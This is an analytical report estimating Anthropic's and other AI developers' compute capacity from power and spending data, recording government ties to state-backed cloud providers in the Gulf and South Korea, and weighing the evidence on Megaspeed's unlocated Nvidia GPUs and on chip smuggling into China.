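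Nvidia's sales mix can't supply the next step, because Anthropic uses Amazon's Trainium chips and Google's TPUs as well as GPUs. Epoch AI finds that Nvidia and TPU fleets provide similar computing per megawatt, so it only separates out Trainium. A Trainium2 chip counts as 0.66 H100e and needs about 871 W, which gives 754 H100e per megawatt, compared with 977 for the rest. With Trainium2 at 52% of the power:

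(0.52 × 754) + (0.48 × 977) = about 860 H100e per megawatt

Multiplying by the model's median of 1,377 MW gives 1.19 million H100e, with a 90% interval of 842,000 to 1.72 million. Raising the Trainium share from 20% to 80% lowers the total by only 15%.

The 52% comes from Project Rainier, Amazon's programme to build Trainium data centres for Anthropic. Epoch AI estimates that the project's Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or 470,000 H100e, using over 600 MW. A site in Mississippi had about another 200,000 H100e, though it is less certain that Anthropic was its only user. Amazon's disclosure of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in total is consistent with this. Those chips would need about 1.2 GW. If half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW was Trainium2, Anthropic would be using 58% of that capacity.

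Rainier provides firm evidence for 500,000 to 700,000 H100e. The other half of the estimate would be mostly Nvidia GPUs and TPUs spread across Amazon's and Google's data centres. Nobody outside the companies has counted these chips, and Epoch AI relies heavily on the rival's memo for this half.

### Three-quarters of the power for 42% of the money

Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2025, 42% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion, but by the memo's figures it had about 74% as much power as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, that its chips may be cheaper or use more power for the same computing, or that the two companies may account for spending differently.

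We can check some of these estimates against Anthropic's S-1, filed in October 2026. The company's compute and infrastructure expense in 2025 was 160% of its $4.585 billion revenue, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*. That is $7.3 billion, close to the $6.8 billion reported earlier. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the first half at only $2.3 billion, which leaves $5.0 billion for the second.

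Growth late in the year is therefore part of the answer. The expense averaged $2.5 billion a quarter in the second half of 2025 and was about $3.4 billion in the first quarter of 2026. The annual rate at the turn of the year was therefore roughly $12 billion, about half of OpenAI's estimated rate. It could be less than half if OpenAI's spending was also concentrated late in the year.

Power efficiency explains almost none of the gap, since the two fleets have about 865 and 890 H100e per megawatt. Most of the remaining gap would have to come from price. On these figures, Anthropic was paying about $1.18 per H100e-hour and OpenAI about $1.60. That discount of about a quarter is believable for a fleet built largely on custom chips. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per hour to own and run than a GB200 of similar rated speed, though that is Google's cost rather than what Google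 charges Anthropic.

If Anthropic instead paid the same price as OpenAI, it had about 880,000 H100e, close to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Together, the power and spending evidence fits 0.9 to 1.2 million H100e better than the upper half of that interval.

Anthropic's growth rate is even less certain. Epoch AI had no power figure for the end of 2024, so it estimated compute from spending, which gave 209,000 H100e. Comparing that with 1.19 million a year later suggests 5.7-fold growth, but some of the increase may come from the change of method. Using 880,000 instead of 1.19 million would give 4.2-fold growth.

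### Models sold through other clouds

It is harder to assign the chips that cloud companies use to run Claude or OpenAI's models for their own customers. Amazon, for example, sells Claude through its Bedrock service (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI record such sales very differently.

Anthropic counts everything the customer pays as its own revenue. It then pays the cloud company for the computing, plus reportedly about half of the gross margin (revenue minus the cost of computing). *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) says the S-1 also records these sales in full. Until 2026, OpenAI booked only its 20% share of Microsoft's sales and paid for none of the computing.

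Suppose a customer spends $100 on each and Anthropic's gross margin is 60%:

| | Claude through Amazon | OpenAI's model through Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays | $100 | $100 |
| Revenue the developer books | $100 | $20 |
| Computing the developer pays for | $40 | $0 |
| Share the developer gives the cloud company | $30 | $0 |
| Developer keeps | $30 | $20 |

The two developers keep fairly similar amounts, but Anthropic reports five times the revenue. Anthropic's compute bill also includes the chips, while OpenAI's does not. OpenAI has objected to Anthropic's accounting, estimating that under OpenAI's rules, Anthropic's annualised revenue in early 2026 would have been about $22 billion instead of $30 billion.

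The main reason not to count these chips as Anthropic's own is that Anthropic may be unable to move them to other work. It also earns less from them than from chips it rents directly. OpenAI's claim to Microsoft's chips has weakened since April 2026, when the companies renegotiated their contract and OpenAI stopped receiving any share of this revenue.

Epoch AI includes the chips that cloud partners use to serve a company's models in its estimate for Anthropic but not for OpenAI, because it assigns chips to whoever pays for them. The amount of computing involved is uncertain. Anthropic paid its cloud partners $360 million in revenue shares in 2025, from which Epoch AI infers that sales through them were about $1 billion and used roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing. Epoch AI puts the partners' share at 20–40% of revenue, so those sales could be anywhere from $0.9 billion to $1.8 billion.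 Including Microsoft's chips might increase the estimate for OpenAI by as much as 25%.

| Treatment of cloud-hosted models | OpenAI | Anthropic | Anthropic as a share of OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow each company's accounts | 1.74 million | 1.19 million | 68% |
| Exclude them for both | 1.74 million | about 1.07 million | 62% |
| Include them for both | up to 2.18 million | 1.19 million | as low as 55% |

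Following the accounts makes Anthropic look larger relative to OpenAI than including the chips for both companies or excluding them for both would. Excluding them is better for comparing the companies' research capacity, and including them is better for estimating how much computing the models use worldwide. In May, Epoch AI treated this computing as an extra 25% on top of Anthropic's total. The September estimate already includes it, so adding 25% to that figure would count it twice.

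Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic with computing, but they also invest in the company, buy its models and compete with it, which makes its compute use even harder to estimate. Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the three companies could "prioritize their own compute needs" (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

### The share of world computing

Epoch AI's estimates also cover three AI labs inside larger companies. For the end of 2025, it published these at launch:

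| Developer | H100e | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The DeepMind and Meta figures rest on guesses about how the parent companies divide their chips. Google owned about 5 million H100e, and Epoch AI assumes 69% of them were running. Google has said that around half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind gets 35% of the cloud half, mostly for businesses using its Gemini models, and 57% of the other half. That comes to 46% of the running chips, but Epoch AI considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible. OpenAI's lead over DeepMind is therefore too small to be reliable, but its lead over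 Anthropic is fairly secure.

Any estimate of the developers' share of world computing also depends on how many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were running. Epoch AI estimates sales of about 20 million H100e by then, of which 16 million would have been running if the lag between sale and operation was one quarter, and 12 million if it was two.

| Assumed lag | World total in operation | OpenAI | OpenAI and Anthropic |
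|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 16 million | 11% | 18% |
| Two quarters | 12 million | 15% | 24% |

In May, Epoch AI put OpenAI's share at 10–15% and the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15–20%. The second row of the table probably overstates both shares, because a longer lag also lowers the estimate of OpenAI's own capacity. With a two-quarter lag, OpenAI would have had about 1.44 million H100e, or 12% of the world total. Its share therefore depends less on the lag than it appears to in the table, and is more likely to be in the lower part of Epoch AI's range.

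### Growth in 2026

Epoch AI has no formal estimate for 2026, but both companies are clearly using much more compute. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. Newer chips should provide more computing per dollar, so Epoch AI expects OpenAI's capacity to more than triple, to above 5 million H100e. Outside forecasts put both companies at 5–6 GW by the end of the year.

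Anthropic's compute expense rose from about $3.4 billion in the first quarter to $5.6 billion in the second. At prices between $1.18 and $1.60 per H100e-hour, $5.6 billion a quarter would pay for 1.6 to 2.2 million H100e. Two known additions, Colossus 1 and an expansion at Rainier's Indiana campus, would raise Anthropic's capacity from 1.19 million to about 1.67 million H100e. The SpaceX deal makes the conversion from spending to capacity less reliable, because Anthropic probably paid SpaceX less than the full rate of $1.25 billion a month at first. If it had paid the full rate in both May and June, all its other computing would have cost less than it did in the first quarter.

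Anthropic's commitments are much larger than its current use. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that an amended filing in November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. The $70.7 billion is about three times Anthropic's annualised compute expense in the second quarter. Some of the payments will be for buildings and power rather than chips.

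Anthropic has also begun leasing chips itself and placing them in dedicated data centres that partners run for it, an arrangement it calls Anthropic Direct. Global Data Center Hub reports that the first of these opened in 2026. As more open, less of Anthropic's computing will appear in the accounts of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and researchers will have to look for it among the companies that lease chips to Anthropic.

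## State-backed clouds in the Gulf and South Korea: recording government ties

A government can own shares in an AI cloud provider, lend it money, rent computing from it and decide whether it can import chips. Different governments may hold these roles at the same company. Saudi Arabia owns HUMAIN, the kingdom's main AI cloud company, but the United States decides how many Nvidia chips HUMAIN can buy.

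### Seven kinds of tie

| Tie | What to record | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Share ownership | State body, percentage, voting rights | Company register, prospectus |
| Grants, loans and tax relief | Amount and terms | Budgets, loan filings |
| Land and power | Site, grid capacity, special permits | Land registry, utility agreements |
| Purchase of chips | Number, and who has title | Procurement database |
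| Government as customer | Agency, civil or military use, value | Contract awards |
| Export licences | Country, chip limit, conditions, end date | Published rules, official announcements |
| Legal power to demand data | Home country of the operator, host country | Statutes, company register |

A single yes-or-no column would hide most of the differences in government ties. Denmark's state investment fund owns 15% of DCAI, the owner of the Gefion supercomputer, according to the State of AI Report. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns a little over 1% of Microsoft. DCAI and Microsoft would get the same "yes" as HUMAIN, although neither fund controls the company it invests in. Counting only majority ownership would fix that, but it would leave out NHN Cloud, a South Korean company that runs thousands of GPUs bought by the South Korean government.

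The ties also give governments different powers. A government that owns a provider can replace its managers, but as a customer it can only take its business elsewhere. As a licensing authority, it can stop the provider's growth without owning or paying for anything.

Help with land, permits and grid connections may be worth more than financial support. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) models a 100 MW data centre in the United States and estimates that a one-year delay would cost it $543 million over its life, compared with $338 million for losing typical state tax incentives. A government that gets a site its power a year sooner may therefore be giving it more than one that waives taxes, but this help wouldn't appear in the government's budget.

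Legal power over data often depends on who runs a data centre rather than who owns it. US law, for example, can require a US cloud company to hand over data it stores abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment. Among projects that reportedly involved AI, the US share of investment was 56%.

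The dataset has separate fields for ownership, the operator's nationality and the involvement of the domestic, US and Chinese governments. It can therefore record that a data centre is publicly owned and has a US operator, which a single column can't. Richardson and colleagues also warn that a government with a legal claim over a site may not control it. Several governments may claim authority over the same site, and which of them has control depends on enforcement and on whether the company cooperates.

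### HUMAIN

Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund owns HUMAIN, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) reported that the company launched in May 2025 and was preparing for a possible share sale 16 months later. A sale could reduce the fund's stake, so the ownership field needs to show the stake as a percentage, with a date.

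HUMAIN probably also has a state lender. In November 2026 it signed $667 million of financing deals with Infra, Saudi Arabia's National Infrastructure Fund, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). At $39 billion per gigawatt, the estimated cost of the Sines campus in Portugal, the money would pay for about 17 MW of capacity.

The published chip figures cover very different stages:

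| Figure | What it refers to | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 600,000 Nvidia chips | Purchase plan, November 2025 | Announced |
| Up to 35,000 GB300s | US export authorisation, November 2025 | Licensed |
| 18,000 GB300s | First phase | Not confirmed as running |
| About 27,000 Nvidia GPUs, up to 84 MW | Expansion, October 2026 | Planned from late 2026 |
| AMD MI355Xs, number unpublished | Systems in Saudi Arabia | Active |

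The first two figures and the expansion come from Hancock (2026), *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*. HUMAIN announced its plan for 600,000 chips hours before the United States authorised less than 6% of that number.

AMD's chips are the only ones in the table confirmed to be working. TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) describes them as live and serving customers in Saudi Arabia and elsewhere. The GPU charts in State of AI Report leave them out because they cover only Nvidia chips.

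The expansion's 84 MW for 27,000 GPUs works out to 3.1 kW per GPU. That is close to the facility power of a B300, so the 84 MW is probably facility power rather than IT power, though it could be IT power if HUMAIN plans to use a newer chip that needs more. If the 27,000 GPUs are in addition to the first phase, the total of 45,000 would exceed the announced licence. HUMAIN would then need another licence, unless the United States was counting each GB300 as a superchip with two GPUs.

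State ownership also doesn't show who will use the chips. The National reports that 50 MW of the 84 MW is for an unnamed US customer, which would be about 16,000 GPUs. HUMAIN and xAI announced a 500 MW data centre in November 2025. HUMAIN's other foreign partners include Amazon's cloud business, Qualcomm and Cisco.

### G42

G42, based in Abu Dhabi, is harder to classify by ownership. Its chairman is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). Its investors include Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and Microsoft, which invested $1.5 billion in 2024. G42 doesn't publish a full breakdown of its shareholders, so it would be hard for an outsider to be much more precise than Hancock, who calls it "Abu Dhabi-backed".

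G42's main project is a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi, based on an agreement between the UAE and US governments. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) calls G42 the UAE's "national AI champion" and says it will lead a group with US partners. The first part of the project is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate, according to OpenAI's May 2025 announcement. Having US companies operate the cluster would give the United States some legal power over it, even though it is on UAE soil.

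By December 2026, builders had finished two buildings for the campus's first 200 MW. The buildings were only entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, so the 200 MW shouldn't count as active. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported that Khazna, the G42 subsidiary developing the campus, was also about to deliver a separate 100 MW data centre in Ajman.

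The State of AI Report lists 35,000 GB300s at Stargate UAE as being installed, the same number that the United States authorised for G42 in November 2025. If this means 35,000 GPUs, they would need 79 MW of IT power, leaving much of the 200 MW unused. If it means 35,000 superchips, which have two GPUs each, they would need 158 MW, or almost exactly 200 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.27. The second reading fits the buildings' power capacity better, but G42 may be planning to add more chips later.

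The licence figure no longer limits G42. Promised exports to the UAE had stalled, but the United States relaxed its controls in July 2026. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) argue in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that it's unclear what the United States got in return.

*Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a new rule, lets UAE government agencies import advanced AI chips without a licence, but explicitly excludes state-owned corporations and government contractors. G42 and its cloud subsidiary, Core42, are therefore listed separately. Their entries expire on 6 April 2027 unless the US government gives notice otherwise. If they haven't become US companies by then, they will have to apply to stay on the list.

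If G42 became a US company, several fields in its record could change differently. Its Abu Dhabi investors might keep their shares while the United States gained more legal power over its data.

HUMAIN has no such exemption. A US rule of 19 November 2026 restored licence requirements for several groups of countries, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). One of these groups, D:4, has long included Saudi Arabia.

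The November rule also restricts whom a provider can serve. Exporters need a licence if they know that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. An H100 scores about 15,800, so about 760 H100s reach the threshold, as do about 300 Blackwell GPUs in GB200 systems. G42's special status doesn't exempt it, because the July rule left restrictions on end uses in force.

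These terms could tighten again. Hancock reported that senior members of Congress pushed for new chip controls in November, after Jensen Huang's fall at Nvidia.

### South Korea's 260,000 GPUs

In October 2025, Nvidia announced that South Korea would get more than 260,000 of its GPUs. Nvidia's announcement divides them roughly as follows:

| Buyer or programme | GPUs |
|---|---|
| Ministry of Science and ICT | up to 50,000 |
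| Samsung | 50,000 |
| SK Group | 50,000 |
| Hyundai Motor Group | 50,000 |
| Naver Cloud | 60,000 |

The state-backed part is at most 19% of the total. The rest belongs to private companies, some of which want GPUs for their own factories and products rather than to rent out. The total also includes the RTX PRO 6000, which is less powerful than the GPU in a GB200 system, so the 260,000 GPUs can't be converted to H100e at the Blackwell rate.

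Far fewer chips are running. The ministry planned a first deployment of 13,000, and State of AI Report lists these at two of the companies that operate them:

| Operator | B200s in total | Procured by the government | For the company's own use |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHN Cloud | 7,656 deployed | 6,120 | about 1,536 |
| Kakao | 2,424 allocated | 2,040 | 384 (inferred) |

A record needs to separate the buyer of the chips from the operator. NHN Cloud runs 7,656 B200s, but the government procured 80% of them. A list by operator would count them all under NHN, while a list by owner might count only 1,536 there and the rest under a government agency, depending on who has title.

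The 1,536 GPUs that NHN can use may also have a government tie. State of AI Report describes Kakao's 2,040 GPUs as 84% of its "allocation", which suggests that the programme also supplied the other 16%, perhaps as payment for running the clusters. If NHN has the same arrangement, the state paid for all 7,656 of its GPUs and lets the company use a fifth of them. The procurement contract should show whether it does.

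The government-procured GPUs at NHN and Kakao total 8,160, which is 63% of the planned first deployment but only 3% of the 260,000. NHN's GPUs appear in two State of AI Report charts, under its own name in one and within the national total in the other, so adding the charts together would count them twice.

In June 2026, Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote that South Korea had no major publicly known AI chip concentrations in operation. NHN's clusters may have started later or been too small to count as major. They have about 16 MW of IT power and 19,000 H100e, less than a sixth of one building at Stargate Abilene.

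### The same record for US providers

Amazon and Microsoft would also get a "yes" in a column for government ties. In December 2022 the US Department of Defense chose them, along with Google and Oracle, for the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability, a contract worth up to $9 billion through 2028. The four companies share that ceiling, and the department pays only for the orders it places. Even if Amazon received the full $9 billion, it would earn about $1.6 billion a year on average, or 2% of its 2022 cloud revenue.

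Amazon and Microsoft also each have cloud services authorised for government work at FedRAMP High and at the Defense Department's Impact Level 6. FedRAMP is the US federal programme that approves cloud services, and its High level covers the most sensitive unclassified data. Impact Level 6 covers data classified up to Secret. An authorisation shows that agencies may use a service, but not whether any of them do or whether their work needs AI chips.

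US companies also depend on export permission for their data centres abroad. The July rule lists Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, but not CoreWeave, among the companies that can bring advanced chips into the UAE without a licence. Their approval has no end date, unlike G42's.

Oracle has a different kind of government tie, as a partner in two supercomputers that the Department of Energy plans at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois. Together they would have 110,000 Blackwell GPUs, more than twice as many as the South Korean ministry's whole programme, although State of AI Report lists both machines only as announced.

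In the next table, blank cells mean that the tie is unknown.

| Tie | HUMAIN | G42 | NHN Cloud | Amazon and Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share ownership | Public Investment Fund | Mubadala and others, shares unpublished | | Small holdings by foreign state funds |
| Grants, loans and tax relief | $667 million in financing | | Possibly chips for its own use | US state tax relief |
| Land and power | | Campus under a US–UAE agreement | | |
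| Purchase of chips | | | 6,120 B200s | |
| Government as customer | | | Science ministry | Civil, defence and intelligence agencies |
| Export licences | US licence for up to 35,000 GB300s | US approval until 6 April 2027 | None needed at present | US approval in the UAE, no end date |
| Legal power to demand data | Saudi Arabia | UAE, and US where US companies operate | South Korea | US, and host countries |

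The US companies have more documented military work than the other three, but HUMAIN and G42 may have some too. The United States publishes many of its contracts, so a comparison based on published contracts will tend to make US providers look more closely tied to the military.

### Nvidia's "sovereign AI" category

Nvidia calls its government-related business "sovereign AI". It made up 15% of the company's data centre revenue in 2025, or about $29 billion, enough to buy roughly 600,000 Blackwell GPUs at $47,000 each. Epoch AI calls the label a marketing term without a clear definition. In practice it refers to projects meant to give a country other than the United States more AI capability or independence. National governments usually promote these projects, but companies own them.

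Many of those companies are probably neoclouds. Nvidia has said that the main customers in this category are based in Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the UK. The category may therefore include Nebius, which is based in the Netherlands, and Nscale, which is based in the UK. Both companies' largest customers include Meta and Microsoft. If Nvidia classifies sales by the buyer's home country, some "sovereign" chips may be used by US hyperscalers.

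The Gulf states and South Korea aren't on Nvidia's list. Their absence makes sense for 2025, since the United States didn't authorise the chips for HUMAIN and G42 until that November.

The label therefore can't be used to fill any of the seven fields, because it doesn't show that a government owns the provider, bought the chips or uses them. Adding "sovereign AI" to an estimate for neoclouds would also count many of the same chips twice. It is safest to treat the 15% as a rough upper limit on the share of Nvidia's 2025 data centre revenue that came from government-backed projects outside the United States, though even that assumes Nvidia used the label broadly.

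### Good evidence and secret ties

Company registers and share prospectuses are the best evidence of ownership, though their usefulness varies by country. If HUMAIN goes ahead with a share sale, its prospectus should contain more about its loans and government customers than any press release has. G42 has no publicly known plans for such a sale.

Procurement databases are good evidence of purchases and contracts, but they have gaps. The US government's public spending database leaves out classified contracts and shows most defence contracts only after 90 days. In 2021, outsiders learned of a National Security Agency cloud contract worth up to $10 billion because Microsoft formally protested its award to Amazon. The CIA also has a cloud contract with five US companies, including Amazon and Microsoft, but the individual orders under it are classified.

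Export licences are strong evidence when a government publishes them. The July rule names G42 and gives an end date. Ordinary US licences are confidential, and HUMAIN's is known only because the Commerce Department announced it. The department said the approval came with security and reporting requirements, but it didn't publish the full terms.

Companies can also make private commitments to a government that has no stake in them. Testimony revealed that Nvidia had agreed to undisclosed conditions with Chinese regulators to get approval for a deal involving an Israeli acquisition (Arab News, *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology*, 2026). A cloud provider could do the same. Demands for customer data are at least as hard to detect, because courts can forbid a company to mention them.

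A record should distinguish ties that a researcher looked for and didn't find from ties that nobody has checked. Entering "none" for both would make the providers that disclose least look the most independent. Even basic facts are often missing. Richardson and colleagues couldn't identify an operator for 53% of their projects, which made up 36% of investment. They also think their figures for Chinese operators are probably too low because so little information is public.

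## Megaspeed: when chips and customers cannot be confirmed

Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs between its founding in 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued the servers and racks at Megaspeed's sites and found the equivalent of about 86,000. That leaves about 50,000 GPUs, or 37% of the imports, that outsiders can't locate. The import and inventory figures come from a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China.

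If Megaspeed has all 136,000 GPUs, it is one of the larger neoclouds, with nearly three times as many as Nscale had in November 2026. It began as a spin-off from 7Road, a Chinese gaming company, and its main data centres are in Malaysia. According to Thairath Online, it imported equipment worth many thousands of times its cash on hand without explaining where the money came from. Neoclouds usually buy chips with borrowed money or customers' prepayments, so this alone doesn't suggest wrongdoing. But most of them name their lenders and largest customers, which gives researchers another way to trace the chips.

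### Allegations and findings

The New York Times put Megaspeed's purchases of Nvidia chips at roughly $2 billion, less than half of Bloomberg's $4.6 billion. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the Times also reported allegations that Megaspeed had either made the chips available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Nvidia denied that Megaspeed had ties to China.

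The US Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024. It asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list the next month. US agents also carried out a check in Singapore that June and interviewed Alice Huang, then Megaspeed's chief executive. The Justice Department later took over the criminal side of the investigation. The two departments published this timeline in November 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

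Nvidia's decision to stop selling to Megaspeed is hard to reconcile with its defence of the company, though it may just have been cautious while the government investigated. Nvidia is not neutral, because it sold chips to Megaspeed and defended it. But it had every reason to find as many of the chips as it could, so it is unlikely to have exaggerated the gap on purpose.

On 23 November, the Commerce Department moved to add Megaspeed and six other companies to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. They now need a licence for anything covered by US export rules, and the department will normally refuse one. The department cited a "significant risk" that the companies were or would become involved in diverting chips. Bot Mutiny noted that the department didn't state in the rule that any diversion took place, and found no reports of criminal charges against Megaspeed.

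| Claim | Who made it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs | Bloomberg | Reported |
| Nvidia catalogued about 86,000 | Bloomberg | Reported |
| Megaspeed's chips went to China | Press allegations | Unproved; Megaspeed denies wrongdoing |
| There is a significant risk of diversion | Commerce Department | Official reason for the blacklisting |
| Megaspeed committed a crime | No prosecutor so far | Under investigation |

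Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections and has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its GPUs, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). The census would be most useful if it listed serial numbers, which Nvidia could check against its sales records. If it only gave another total, the same questions about dates and definitions would remain.

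### Possible reasons for the gap

The method behind the allegation is a subtraction:

unlocated GPUs = GPUs imported − GPUs seen on site

The result can be positive for several innocent reasons. The simplest is that the two counts may have different dates. The import figure runs to November 2025, but Epoch AI's report doesn't date Nvidia's inventory. Any GPUs that arrived after the inventory, or were in transit at the time, would appear to be missing.

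Other GPUs may have been in storage. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when new US permit rules for Southeast Asia were due to start, according to a news item carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. If so, at least 68,000 GPUs arrived or were on order in that time, and few companies could have found power for that many at once. CoreWeave probably had 30,000 to 80,000 GPUs waiting for space at the end of 2025, so 50,000 in storage isn't absurd. At 72 per rack, they would fill about 700 racks, which a warehouse could hold.

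Storage becomes a weaker explanation over time. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 per GPU, the 50,000 GPUs cost about $1.7 billion. A company with little cash would be under pressure to start earning money from them, and by November Megaspeed had had six months to find space for them.

The GPUs could also be running at sites Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch AI assumes that about 80% of the missing chips are B200s. If the rest are Hoppers, the missing chips would need about 98 MW of IT power, nearly as much as one building at Stargate Abilene. A single site of that size would be visible from above, but GPUs spread over small rented halls would not. Megaspeed may also have lawfully sold some of the GPUs to another company in the region, in which case it should have invoices.

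Another possible source of error is the conversion of units, because Nvidia catalogued servers and racks, and the figure of 86,000 was derived from those counts. Counting each superchip as one GPU would make the on-site total too low. Nvidia is unlikely to have made that mistake, but someone summarising its records could have.

The gap is a good reason to investigate, but it is poor evidence of how many chips reached China. Epoch AI's model is consistent with any number from zero to all 50,000.

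### Smuggling and offshore rental

Renting GPUs to Chinese customers can't explain the gap, because the rented machines would still be in Malaysia. Offshore rental lets a Chinese customer use a chip without changing its owner or location, whereas smuggling moves the chip into China and usually gives it a new owner.

The New York Times's two allegations also differed in legal status. In early 2026, US rules generally let Chinese companies rent advanced chips abroad if the companies weren't on a sanctions list and the work wasn't for a prohibited use. The allegation about making chips available to Chinese companies could therefore describe an ordinary cloud business.

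That changed with the US rule of 19 November 2026, which requires a licence for about 300 or more Blackwell GPUs serving Chinese companies. Capacity at linked data centres is added together, according to Morrison Foerster. A later change of use also needs a licence, so the rule still applies if a provider finds its Chinese customers after the chips arrive. Data centres that already had such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

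The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for US-owned buyers. Offshore rental is therefore still possible, but at any useful scale it now depends on US permission. The status of past rentals may also be unsettled, since Morrison Foerster calls the rule's assertions about them "contestable".

### How many chips were smuggled

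Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s into China in 2024 and 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate averages two models, one of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and one of chips on sale in China.

The diversion model starts from a list of alleged cases:

estimate = alleged chips × share of allegations that are accurate ÷ share of smuggling that is detected

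The cases add up to about 282,000 H100e. Megaspeed, with 111,000, and a US indictment of employees of the server maker Supermicro, with 141,000, account for nearly 90% of the total. The indictment alleges that $2.5 billion of servers went to a front company, but explicitly traces only $510 million of them to China. Epoch AI assumes that between half and all of the $2.5 billion of servers were diverted.

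For the other inputs, Epoch AI uses medians of about 80% for accuracy and 25% for detection. The detection rate is based partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Here is a rough version of the calculation, taking three-quarters of the Supermicro chips and all of the smaller cases:

| Share of Megaspeed's 50,000 GPUs that reached China | Chips in alleged cases | Estimated total smuggled |
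|---|---|---|
| None | 134,000 H100e | 430,000 H100e |
| Half | 190,000 H100e | 610,000 H100e |
| All | 245,000 H100e | 780,000 H100e |

The full model's median is 530,000, perhaps because it also discounts the smaller cases. Megaspeed strongly affects this half of the estimate, since every H100e of its GPUs that reached China implies about three more H100e of undetected smuggling.

The detection rate affects the estimate even more. In the middle row, a rate of 10% would give 1.5 million H100e and a rate of 80% would give 190,000. Epoch AI's text gives 10–80% as the 90% interval for the rate, while a footnote gives 10–60%. An upper limit of 60% would raise the low estimate to about 250,000.

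The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each generally selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It then adds an allowance for companies that arrange their own smuggling, since it estimates that about 82% of the chips pass through sellers that journalists can find. The model's median estimate is 700,000 H100e, with an interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

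The two models' estimates overlap, but averaging them makes the final interval look too precise. In each simulation run, Epoch AI averages one result from each model, so high and low errors partly cancel. This is reasonable if the errors are independent. If one model is roughly right and the other is wrong, the interval should cover the results of both, from about 200,000 to 2 million.

Earlier estimates give only limited support, because they share much of the same evidence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI borrowed parts of its resale method. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. CNAS warned that the data were "patchy and likely unreliable", and several brokers could have been advertising the same chips.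 An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure to estimate 452,000 H100e through 2025.

### Smuggled and official sales

Nvidia has officially sold Chinese customers about 400,000 H100e since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The median estimate for smuggling over only two years is 1.65 times that, but the low end is about a quarter below official sales. Smugglers may well have brought in more computing capacity than Nvidia sold officially.

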